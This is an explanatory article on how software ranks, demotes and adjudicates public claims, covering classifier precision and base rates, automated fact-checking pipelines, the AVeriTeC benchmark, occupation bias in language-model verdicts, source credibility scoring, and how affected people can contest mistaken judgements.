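# Automated ranking and adjudication of public claims, and how people can contest the result

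## What it means to judge a claim by machine and to contest the judgement

Automated adjudication of public claims is the use of software to judge statements that people make in public, or to decide how many others will see them. A claim is a statement about the world that someone could in principle check against evidence, such as that a company halted a vaccine trial, that a minister voted against a bill, or that a photograph shows last week's flood. Search engines, social media platforms, chatbots and crowd-rating programmes handle vast numbers of these claims, often without anyone looking at the individual post. Some of these systems produce a verdict, such as true, false, misleading or not enough evidence. Others only move a post up or down a feed. Both kinds make mistakes, and the people affected do not always have a way to get them corrected.

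### From newsrooms to platforms, crowds and models

Journalists have long checked claims, but platforms supplied much of the money that made fact-checking a separate trade. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) dates its rapid growth to the mid-2010s, when social media companies, especially Meta, began to pay for it. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts about 180 active projects worldwide at the end of 2016 and a peak of 464 in 2024. By early 2025, nearly 160 projects, about a third of the total, took part in Meta's programme, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with user-written notes modelled on X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate short corrections that appear under posts. Neowin's *Meta is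 launching its version of Community Notes in the US* reported that X had relied on this approach since 2021 and that Meta would begin its own tests in March.

The same year, the American foreign aid agency USAID closed, which cut media funding in much of the world. In the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% of responding organisations reported falling revenue and 38.3% had cut staff. Ryan found that ten projects opened in 2025 while more than 30 stopped, and that 437 remained on 1 June 2026. The field may shrink further. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it intended to switch from fact-checking to notes there once the notes worked well, though Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports no change to fact-checking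 during the test. Both fact-checkers and the public now use language models. More than half of the fact-checkers in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had built AI tools into their work, and Stremlau and colleagues observe that people increasingly ask AI systems about claims themselves.

### Ranking, filtering and adjudicating

Ranking puts claims or sources in order. Someone who searches for "does vitamin D prevent flu" may find a public health page at the top of the results and a supplement shop's blog on the second page. The ranking does not label the blog false, and a reader who keeps looking can still find it.

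Filtering hides material or makes it harder to come across. For example, a woman might share an article with 400 friends on Facebook, but only a dozen see it because the platform has lowered its place in their feeds. This is usually called demotion. The post stays up, and anyone with the link can read it.

Adjudicating a claim means giving a verdict on it. For example, a man pastes a rumour about a bank failure into a chatbot, and the chatbot replies that the rumour is false.

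Products often combine these acts. In Meta's fact-checking programme, as PolitiFact describes it, Meta surfaced candidate posts, fact-checkers chose among them, did original reporting and rated the claims, and Meta then reduced the distribution of those rated false or misleading. People did the adjudicating, while software did the filtering. These acts can also occur separately. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, points out that a note under a post brings no demotion, whereas a rating of false, altered or partly false can. A platform can also demote a post based on a statistical guess and publish no verdict. This last arrangement is the worst for anyone who wants to object, because there is no verdict to dispute and an undisclosed demotion looks much like a lack of interest from readers.

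### Credibility, truth and helpfulness

Credibility is how far a claim or source deserves belief given what an observer can see, such as the source's record. A credibility score expresses this as a number so that a system can rank or filter by it. The score does not establish whether a claim is true, because that depends on the world rather than on what the observer can see. A newspaper with an excellent record can print a wrong casualty figure while an anonymous account with few followers has the right one. A system that ranks by source may do well on average and still place the wrong figure above the right one.

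Helpfulness is even further from accuracy, because it describes how people receive a correction. Meta and X publish a note when enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The Oversight Board says this assumes that agreement among diverse, independent raters acting in good faith is a reliable stand-in for accuracy. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of health notes, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It used automated checks to assess notes for relevance and correctness. Among notes that people had rated helpful, 11.7% failed on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Errors in the automated checks may account for some of these failures, but two human experts who reviewed 89 of the disputed notes concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour.

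Ratings also change when the facts presumably have not. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 43,782 notes that had been displayed under posts between November 2022 and July 2024, and found that 30.2% of them later disappeared. Some of those were surely bad notes that later raters caught, but the evidence is unlikely to have changed in three cases out of ten.

Raters who reject a note often do not dispute its accuracy. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined notes flagging posts whose truth users had questioned. Raters gave the reason "note not needed" in 54.3% of the "not helpful" ratings on those notes, and "incorrect" in only 29.4%. "Not needed" can be a polite way of saying that the post was right, so the two reasons may overlap more than they appear to.

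It is still reasonable to measure helpfulness. An accurate note about the wrong part of a post corrects nothing, and a correction that one political camp dismisses on sight will do little for that camp. Problems arise when people read the label as a verdict or expect notes to do a fact-checker's job. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found a corrective note on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta responds that notes now outnumber the old fact-checks two to one. Both figures can be right, because contributors can attach notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which the fact-checking programme did not cover.

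### Four outcomes, and why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system can only accept or reject a claim, and the claim is either true or false. (Real verdicts such as "misleading" fit this poorly, but that doesn't matter here.) The system is right when it accepts a true claim or rejects a false one. Rejecting a true claim is a false alarm, and accepting a false claim is a miss. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, which in content moderation means the share of flagged posts that are false.

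In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 2% are false. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 931,000 | 49,000 (false alarms) | 980,000 |
| False posts | 2,000 (misses) | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 933,000 | 67,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 67,000 posts and is right about 18,000 of them, so its precision is about 27%. Nearly three of every four people whose posts it flags have told the truth. The cause is the size of the two groups: 5% of 980,000 is a far bigger number than 90% of 20,000. If p is the share of posts that are false, c the share of false posts the classifier catches and f the share of true posts it wrongly flags, then

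precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

With p at 20% and everything else unchanged, precision rises to about 82%. With p at 2%, halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% raises precision only to 42%. Companies like to quote overall accuracy, which doesn't show how precision changes. With p at 2% and the original 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier handles 94.9% of posts correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

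The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how common the target is, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work on it by Bar-Hillel from 1980. *Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (2023) suggests how much the base rate can matter in practice. It describes a model for spotting misinformation sites that its developers ran on two pools of candidates drawn from a network of browser traffic. Among sites one link from the starting points, the model's estimated precision was 0.78. When the developers extended the search to two links, where misinformation sites were presumably scarcer, precision fell to 0.47, which implies that more than half of the 2,046 sites it flagged were not misinformation sites.

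How much precision a classifier needs depends on what happens to the items it flags. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) describes a classifier that ran over 1.3 million websites in five days, with a precision of 0.05 on its disinformation label. The researchers called that good enough to use, which was reasonable for their purpose because people could quickly discard the false alarms, and the exercise found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported before. The same precision would be indefensible in a system that demoted every site it flagged.

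High scores on a test set are also limited evidence that a model will judge other posts correctly. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) chose two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to find cancer misinformation on Reddit after each had caught 98% of the misinformation in a set of posts labelled by people. On the full collection, one flagged 2.19% of posts and the other 2.75%. Both flagged 1,730 of the same posts, but another 3,153 were flagged by only one model, so one of the two must have been wrong about each of those. The study kept only the posts that both models flagged, which is a sensible precaution for research but is not available to a platform running a single model.

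Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post is flagged. A lower threshold catches more falsehoods but also flags more true posts. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) treat that choice as an ethical one. This seems right, because the threshold determines how many truthful people a platform wrongs for each falsehood it stops.

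### What it takes to contest a decision

A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge an outcome and have it changed if it is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as providing enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Read literally, that definition would allow a platform to provide full information but have nobody to receive complaints. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) goes further, requiring a way for people to object and a process for reviewing the decision. The wider sense seems right for public claims, because an author whose claim has been demoted gains little from evidence that nobody will review.

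Explaining a judgement is part of making it contestable, but is far from enough. A counterfactual explanation, a common type, describes the change in the input that would have altered the result. For example, an author might learn that a post would not have been flagged without the words "miracle cure". This could help the author get past the filter, but it doesn't establish whether the claim was false. Researchers call it recourse when people use such information to get a better result next time. Recourse treats the decision as correct, whereas people contest a decision because they think it may be wrong. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) adds that an explanation of a system's internal logic does not show whether the system followed the rules that govern it.

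What would justify a reversal, then? Freiesleben and colleagues separate two complaints that are easy to run together. The first is that the decision got the world wrong: the claim is true. The second is that the decision departed from what the evidence before the system warranted, given the threshold its owner had chosen. All 49,000 authors in the example above have the first complaint. Many of them may lack the second, because a true claim can look exactly like a hundred hoaxes. They go on to name the evidence that should move a decision maker, and each item carries over to public claims:

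- wrong input, as when software links a post to an old hoax that the post does not in fact repeat;
- overlooked evidence, such as an official record that settles the matter;
- conflicting results from models that are equally well supported, as with the Reddit posts.

The last of these is the weakest in a dispute about truth. If two models disagree about a claim, the flag depends on an arbitrary choice of model. That is a good reason to review the judgement, but the claim may still be false.

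Human oversight before a decision is a different safeguard. A moderator who confirms each flag before the post drops can prevent errors, but the author cannot submit anything for the moderator to consider. The moderator is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. At 27% precision, a good moderator would have to overrule the classifier on almost three flags in four, and one who habitually agrees with it does little except delay the decision.

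An appeal is a request for the same body or an independent one to review a particular decision after it has been made. An appeal form alone does not make a system contestable, because it does not help an author who never learns that their claim was demoted, or whose reviewer has no power to reverse the demotion. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws a fuller sequence from Lyons and colleagues: notice of the decision, notice that one can contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and a review. It also reports an argument for contesting earlier, while designers are still choosing the data and the rules. A complaint that a 5% false-alarm rate is too high belongs at that stage, because no single appeal can settle it.

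### Who may want to contest

Much of the theory of contestability was developed for decisions about loans and job applications, which concern one person who knows a decision has been made. A public claim has several interested parties, and they want different things. The author wants a flag removed. The source, such as a small medical news site, may object to a score that demotes everything it publishes, regardless of each article's merits. A reader may object to no longer seeing a true post, or to a chatbot's wrong answer. The person the claim is about may object that the system failed to flag it. If a viral post falsely accuses a teacher of assault and the system misses it, there may be no decision on record for her to appeal. Meta's fact-checking programme notifies people who posted or shared a rated item, so she would not receive a notice.

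Scholars also disagree about who should have to prove the case. For Huang and Grote, the affected person must detect the error, while the model's makers must show that it is reliable in general. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* instead puts the burden on the operator to show that the individual decision was fair and followed the relevant norms. The second view is stronger when the platform holds the evidence, because the author of a demoted post can document the claim but cannot inspect the score, the threshold or the old verdict that the software applied to it. The teacher's case is harder, because she may have to prove that something never happened.

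## How automated fact-checking turns a sentence into a verdict

An automated fact-checker is usually a chain of programs. One picks out a claim and another looks for an earlier verdict on it. If there is none, others search for evidence, choose a verdict and write an explanation.

Suppose a woman in a port town posts, "Unemployment doubled last year and nobody talks about it." The town's shipyard has closed, and the number of unemployed people there rose from 3,000 to 6,100. Nationally, the unemployment rate rose from 4.0% to 4.4%. This example is invented, but real claims raise the same problems.

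### Picking out the claim

The first stage selects claims worth checking from posts. A classifier or a language model scores each sentence on whether it states something checkable and whether enough people would care about the answer. For example, it keeps "unemployment doubled last year" and drops "Nobody talks about it". The obvious errors are passing a joke and missing a claim that matters.

A less obvious error is losing the context. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, give "unemployment is rising" as an example of a claim that nobody can check without knowing the place and the period. They were building a test set from published fact-checks, so their annotators could add the missing details to each claim from the fact-checker's article. A live system has only the post and whatever account information it can access. If it assumes that the post is about the whole country,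 the claim becomes "the national unemployment rate doubled in 2025", which is false and not what the woman meant. The verdict on her post can then be wrong even if every later stage works perfectly.

### Matching the claim to an old one

Claim matching takes the cleaned-up claim and a database of finished fact-checks, and returns either an old verdict or no match. The usual method starts with a model that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b:

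similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. If it is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the two sentences as the same claim.

*FACTors* (2025), a dataset of fact-checks from many organisations, used 1,000 hand-labelled pairs of claims to choose a similarity threshold of 0.88, because 95% of the pairs above it made the same claim. That figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because the sample covered all levels of similarity evenly. In a real collection, pairs just above the threshold are presumably far more common than near-duplicates, and they are the most likely to be wrong. The remaining matches were not checked by hand, and both false matches and misses were expected. A threshold that suits one task also doesn't carry over to another. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (2026), which used semantic similarity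 to find contaminated claims in benchmarks, chose 0.6 after comparing possible thresholds with human labels on 180 claims.

The typical error is matching two sentences that share a topic and wording but differ in meaning. "Unemployment doubled last year" and "unemployment did not double last year" share almost every word. A fact-check from 2021 may contain the woman's exact sentence but concern a different year. Asking a language model to compare the two statements can help. One prompt in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) includes instructions to consider the timeframe and not to match a statement with its negation.

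A tool can also leave the decision to a person. The one described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) compares the first 100 characters of a text with a database of known fakes, then shows the user any match scoring over 40, with a link to the original debunk. A user who follows the link can see that the debunk is about 2021, which may go unnoticed if software applies the old verdict automatically.

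### Finding evidence

When there is no match, the system has to find evidence. It turns the claim into search queries, splits the resulting pages into passages and ranks them by shared words, embeddings or both. The output is a small set of passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that returns at most eight.

Whether a system finds the evidence it needs depends a lot on the search query. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test on 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself turned up complete evidence for 6 of them, compared with 9 for machine-written questions and 16 for questions written by human annotators. A good question about the woman's post would be how many people in her town were out of work at the start and end of the year, but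 a system can't produce that question if it dropped the town at an earlier step.

Some pages are also hard for software to read. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition on claims that combine images and text. The organisers supplied a store of web pages, but some entries were empty because of login walls, and others held only menus or cookie notices. The winning team reloaded the pages with browser software and gained 24.4% more text about the written part of the claims.

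Pavlíček's team measured how much harder it is to verify claims when the system has to find the evidence itself. They tested 293 claims, first using small collections of only the evidence annotators had picked, then using full collections, which held about 20 million passages for the Wikipedia-based claims. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. On real-world claims it fell from 65% to 36%, although part of that drop may come from replacing the annotators' tidy answers with raw web text. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search, but showed no clear gain.

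The Wikipedia results point to another typical error, reading too much into related material. Annotators had marked 65 of those claims as lacking enough information. The system agreed on 49 of them when it used the small stores, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65. When it used all of Wikipedia, it agreed on only 14 and gave firm verdicts on nearly all the rest. The researchers did not check whether some of those firm verdicts were justified.

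### Choosing a verdict and explaining it

In the verdict stage, a language model reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict, often with a note on whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. Some systems then apply fixed rules to the model's reply. Given only the national figures, the model should return "refuted" for the system's rewritten version of the woman's claim.

Models often make mistakes even when they have the right evidence. With the small stores, Pavlíček and colleagues counted 62 errors on claims for which reference evidence existed, and in 56 of those cases all of it had reached the model. The most common mistake was to withhold a verdict. In 33 cases the system returned "not enough information" even though the annotators had a firm answer and the model had all the reference evidence. The model declined to decide in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18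 the system's rules replaced the model's verdict. One rule required extra proof for claims that reported what somebody had said, and the system wrongly applied it to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb of reporting.

These counts come from a single small model, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The same kinds of failure did appear when they gave ten models identical evidence. When they repeated the small-store test with identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. An author who resubmits a post may therefore get a different answer without new evidence or better reasoning.

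In the last stage, a language model uses the verdict and the evidence to write the short explanation that the public sees. Its typical error is a fluent explanation that the evidence does not support. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT, without a search tool, on a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens. It gave the right verdict but cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture. Pavlíček's team found the reverse error on a claim about Labor Day, where the model's reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false but its verdict field read "supported". An explanation therefore gives someone contesting a verdict something specific to dispute, but it isn't a dependable account of how the system reached that verdict.

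### How AVeriTeC scores a system

AVeriTeC, the test set that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built, contains 4,568 real claims checked by 50 organisations. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answers with sources, and gave each claim one of four verdicts:

- supported;
- refuted;
- not enough evidence;
- conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which covers both sources that disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

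If the woman had used her town's figures to suggest that the national economy was collapsing, the fourth verdict would fit.

A system gets credit for a correct verdict only if it has also found adequate evidence. For N claims,

score = (number of claims with a correct verdict and evidence recall above t) / N.

Evidence recall is the share of facts in the annotators' evidence that the system's evidence also covers. The threshold for earning credit was 0.5 in 2025. If the annotators' evidence on unemployment contained four facts and a system found only one, it would earn nothing for correctly answering "refuted". If it found three, it would earn full credit.

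The condition keeps programs from scoring well by guessing. Journalists mostly check claims they suspect are false, and 71.9% of the 2025 test claims were refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get that share of the verdicts right without reading anything. Figures for verdict accuracy alone should therefore be compared with what guessing would score. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 75.2% for HerO, one of the systems it compares on AVeriTeC's development set, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 61.0%.

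Judging whether evidence is adequate is difficult. To establish how much South Africans drink, one annotator used the country's rank in Africa and another used litres per person. Both methods are sound, but a system that used one could lose marks if the reference evidence used the other. Until 2025 the organisers compared evidence by word overlap, which had almost no correlation with human ratings. They then switched to a language model that compares individual facts, and its scores correlate at about 0.4 with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system covered. In the human evaluation, people rated 79% of the evidence samples as mostly or very relevant but gave 41% of the samples one of the two lowest marks for coverage. The score therefore measures how closely a system's evidence resembles the annotators', and some systems with good evidence for their verdicts fail it.

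### Recent results and their limits

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first competition on this benchmark. The table compares it with the 2025 text competition and the 2026 image-and-text competition.

| Competition | Test claims | Share refuted | How organisers compared evidence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
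| 2024, text | 1,215 | 66.5% | Word overlap | 63% |
| 2025, text | 1,000 | 71.9% | Language model, threshold 0.5 | 33.17% |
| 2026, images and text | 352 | 78.1% | Language model, threshold 0.3 | 54.55% |

The 63% and 33% scores come from different tests, so the fall does not mean that the technology got worse. The 2025 organisers used newer claims and a different evidence test, and they required every system to run open models on a single graphics processor in no more than a minute per claim on average. The change of evidence test alone altered the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reprints the scores under both methods. Under the old one, the winning system got 0.41 and the system that finished fifth got 0.49. The hardware limit also kept out the largest commercial models, so a well-funded platform in late 2026 might score above 33%. The organisers did try GPT-4o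 inside the winning system and got 26.9%, but they had not tuned the system for it. The 2026 winner beat a baseline of 11.36%, but on different material and with a less strict evidence requirement.

Scores by claim type are more informative than the totals. The 2025 winner scored 0.40 on refuted claims, 0.18 on supported ones, 0.10 where evidence was lacking and 0.06 on conflicting or cherry-picked claims. These scores suggest that such systems are much better at identifying false claims than at confirming true ones. However, the 0.18 does not mean that the system called 82% of true claims false, because missing evidence also lowers the score. Across the teams, numerical claims such as the one about unemployment averaged 0.16, and claims about events averaged 0.30.

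Evidence from after the claim can inflate all of these scores, because a platform judging a new rumour would not have it. A system checking a claim from January, for example, should not see an article from March that settles it. AVeriTeC's annotators searched only for documents published before the claim, but search engines sometimes get dates wrong. Where the date of the claim was unknown, the annotators used the date of the fact-check. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites. A model may also have seen the answer in training. Akhtar and colleagues estimate that the most popular model in the 2025 competition had seen text up to March 2025, while the test claims date from 2024.

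Human disagreement blurs the target as well. When a second group of annotators redid 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement on the verdict came to κ = 0.619. This version of kappa subtracts the agreement that random choice among four verdicts would produce, so that

κ = (observed agreement − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25),

which puts the observed agreement at about 71%. For the dataset itself, the builders also threw out any claim on which annotators still disagreed after a second round. The benchmark is thus missing some of the hardest disputes, and some of the "errors" it records are answers that a careful person could defend. Both the dataset's builders and the organisers of the 2025 competition warn against using this material to design automated content moderation.

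### How errors add up along the chain

Say that a system selects the right claim 90% of the time, handles matching correctly 85% of the time, finds the right evidence 85% of the time and draws the right verdict from it 80% of the time. If errors at each stage are independent, the whole chain is right in

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.52,

or about 52% of cases. No stage looks bad by itself, but nearly half of all claims go wrong somewhere.

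Independence is rarely a safe assumption, and without it the same four percentages are consistent with the chain being right anywhere from 40% to 80% of the time. If no claim fails at more than one stage, the failures add up to 10 + 15 + 15 + 20 = 60%, which leaves 40% right. If the failures overlap as much as possible, every claim that fails at an earlier stage also fails at the verdict stage, so only 20% go wrong.

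In practice, errors probably fall on the same claims to some extent, because a vague or numerical claim is hard at every stage. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence on 215 claims with a firm answer, no model withheld a verdict on 76 of the claims, while at least seven withheld one on 26. An early mistake also causes later ones. Once the system has dropped the woman's town, it will look for the wrong old fact-check and then for the wrong statistics.

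Multiplying the percentages gives an exact result if each one is the success rate among the claims that all earlier stages got right. Developers who test each stage separately on clean input measure different rates, and multiplying those gives only an estimate.

The system can also reach a correct verdict when an earlier step fails. For 60 of the real-world claims, the full collection lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited, and the system still gave the right verdict on 23. Other pages may have provided enough evidence, or the model may have guessed correctly by chance in a set where two thirds of the answers were "refuted". The share of correct verdicts therefore doesn't show how often every step worked.

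### Whether the poster's job changes the verdict

A model that checks posts is often given the account name as well as the claim, as when someone asks a chatbot such as Grok about a post on X. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, October 2026) examines whether the poster's job affects the model's answer, and whether post-training causes any such effect. Post-training is the later phase in which developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

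The design relies on minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in a single detail. The researchers took claims that PolitiFact had already rated and attached invented account descriptions. Only the poster's job changed between versions, from line cook to warehouse lead, accountant or vice-president at a logistics company. They then measured how much probability the model gave to "False" as opposed to "True". A positive gap between the lower-status and higher-status versions means that the model favors "False" more when the poster has a lower-status job.

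One study compared six model families before and after post-training, using 1,792 claims and randomised profiles. Doubt about lower-status posters rose reliably in only two models, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, by about 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points near even odds (0.023 and 0.021 on the study's statistical scale). Both models were trained with an openly published recipe called Tülu-3. Meta post-trained the same base model that Tülu-3 70B started from, and its version showed no such rise. This is good evidence that the recipe matters, rather than post-training in general.

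A follow-up on OLMo-2 with minimal pairs and 400 new claims found that the model slightly favoured claims posted by cooks and warehouse workers before post-training (a gap of −0.009) and slightly disfavoured them afterwards (+0.014). The model encoded the poster's job equally well throughout, but the job's effect on its answers reversed at the stage where it was trained on example conversations.

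The practical effect is small, since only about 2% of the pairs received different final verdicts. Before training, those differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 points. Training mostly removed this leniency, leaving the differences roughly balanced. AlDahoul and Zaki also ran the minimal pairs on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none was harsher towards lower-status posters. One, Claude Haiku 4.5, was measurably more lenient towards them.

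The study used synthetic accounts and English-language claims, mostly about the United States, with four occupations standing in for social status. The researchers traced the mechanism in only one model family and could not identify the training data behind it. They also found that training can shift a model's response to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as 0.029, more than either job effect, so they counted a job effect only if it exceeded this kind of drift. The results show that a training recipe can change whose claims a model treats as credible without any sign that its makers intended it, and that testing one model reveals little about another. They do not show that fact-checking systems in use discriminate by class.

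A poster's record had a clearer influence. All seven commercial models were more doubtful of a new claim when two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. The shift was 1.3 to 7.0 points out of 100 in the six models that gave ratings, although the one-word verdicts barely changed in three of them. Giving some weight to past behaviour is reasonable, and source scores rest on the same idea, but the record is unreliable if the earlier verdicts were wrong.

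### One verdict on many posts

Claim matching saves a lot of work because rumours keep returning in new variations, but it also means that a single mistake can reach everyone who made the same claim. If 100 stored verdicts, 80 of them right, are each applied to 1,000 posts, the 20 wrong verdicts mislabel 20,000 posts. A system that judged all 100,000 posts separately, with the same accuracy and independent errors, would also mislabel about 20,000, but the errors would be spread across the claims. Of 1,000 posts making the same true claim, about 800 would pass and 200 would not, and that inconsistency would be a clue that something was wrong. When a matched verdict is wrong, all 1,000 posts get the same wrong label, so there is no inconsistency to reveal the mistake.

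A bad match causes a different problem by attaching a correct earlier verdict to a new post that makes another claim. Google's Reviewed Claims feature, which showed fact-checks beside publishers in search results, drew complaints about such mismatches. At 95% precision, 50 of every 1,000 matched posts carry a verdict on a claim they don't make.

Grouping posts can make this worse. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) links any two posts whose similarity exceeds 0.88 and treats each connected group of posts as one claim that a single fact-check could address. This is convenient for studying how rumours persist, but it would be a risky way to apply verdicts, because two posts can end up in the same group without being similar to each other. For example, "National unemployment doubled" might link to "unemployment doubled", which might link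 to "unemployment doubled in our town".

The two mistakes also need different corrections. If the stored verdict is wrong, reversing it once can clear every post that was matched to it, if the platform kept track of them. When only the match is wrong, the verdict should stay and the platform has to detach the post from it. The woman in the port town may accept that national unemployment did not double. She needs someone to compare the old claim with what she wrote, and until that happens, the mistaken rating could also lead a model to rate her next post as less credible.

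## Scoring sources and demoting posts

Checking every claim is slow, and there may not be any evidence about a new claim yet. A system can avoid both problems by giving each newspaper, website or account a credibility score and applying it to everything that source publishes. The score is available as soon as a post appears, and a single score can cover thousands of articles.

A source's score measures its average accuracy, so a system that relies on it will misjudge some individual reports. Suppose a local news blog and a national newspaper each publish 1,000 reports, and the blog gets 700 right while the newspaper gets 980 right. A system that hides the blog and promotes the newspaper will stop 300 false reports, but it will also hide 700 true ones and promote 20 false ones. Some of the blog's true reports may be about local matters that nobody else covers, and the newspaper's mistakes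 may spread further because people trust it.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A source's accuracy can be estimated by checking a sample of its claims and calculating the share that are true. Nobody has done this for most of the web, so computer scientists looked for a way to estimate together which claims are true and which sources are accurate. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues tried this at Google on billions of statements. They built on a simpler voting model that Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava published in 2009.

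In the simple model, every question has one true answer and n possible false ones. A source of accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A, and each false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. The source is therefore nA/(1 − A) times more likely to give a particular answer if that answer is true than if another one is. Taking the logarithm lets the evidence from different sources be added together, so each source casts a vote of

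vote = ln(nA / (1 − A))

for its answer. If no answer is favoured in advance, the probability of an answer v is

P(v) = exp(total vote for v) / sum of exp(total vote) over all answers.

Suppose three websites list a politician's birthplace, and there are ten possible false answers. One site with an accuracy of 0.9 lists Leeds, which gets ln(90) ≈ 4.5 votes. Two sites with accuracies of 0.6 list Hull, and each adds ln(15) ≈ 2.7 votes, so Hull wins by 5.4 to 4.5. If the second Hull site copied the first, its vote should not count because it adds no evidence, and Leeds wins by 4.5 to 2.7.

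| | Vote for Leeds | Vote for Hull | Probability of Leeds | Probability of Hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sites are independent | 4.5 | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| One Hull site copied the other | 4.5 | 2.7 | 79% | 13% |

The two weaker sites can win because independent sources rarely make the same mistake when ten wrong answers are possible. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, while the chance that both give the same wrong answer is only 0.4 × 0.4 / 10 = 1.6%. This advantage disappears if one site copies the other. Dong and colleagues assumed that sources were independent, and acknowledged that detecting copying among billions of web sources remained an open problem. This is a serious limitation for news, because many outlets reprint the same agency story.

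The number of possible answers also affects the weight of each vote. Many disputed claims are either true or false, so n is 1. The site with an accuracy of 0.9 then has a vote of 2.2, and each site with an accuracy of 0.6 has a vote of 0.4. It would take six of the weaker sites, all independent, to outvote the better one.

These examples take the accuracies as given, but a real system has to estimate them. The algorithm starts by assigning every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8, and computes the probability of each answer. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A source therefore scores well by agreeing with other sources that score well. This lowers the score of the first site to report an unexpected truth, and can raise the score of every site that repeats a widely copied falsehood.

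Starting from trusted information can help. When Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a public database of facts, their main model's squared error in judging facts fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The actual improvement may be smaller, because many of the labels they used to measure the error also came from Freebase.

### Separating a source's mistakes from the software's

The 2015 model also dealt with errors in reading web pages. Its input was simple statements, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Programs called extractors pulled these statements from pages and often got them wrong. An extractor might misread a statement that someone is "president of" a company and record the company as the person's nationality.

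Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. The extractors make mistakes, and "USA" and "Kenya" each appear 12 times in their output. The earlier method treated every pairing of an extractor and a page as a separate source, so the two answers looked equally well supported. The newer model first estimates what each page actually contains, giving more weight to reliable extractors, and then counts the pages that support each answer. If those estimates are correct and every page has an accuracy of 0.6, the probability of "USA" is 99.5%.

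A publisher contesting a low score caused by an extractor misreading a page only needs to show what the page says, not prove that a disputed claim is true. A single score for the whole site makes this kind of mistake hard to detect unless the system also keeps the extracted statements it was based on.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted statements to estimate the accuracy of about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They compared the results with PageRank, which measures a page's importance by the links pointing to it. In a random sample of 2,000 websites, the two measures were almost unrelated. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy.

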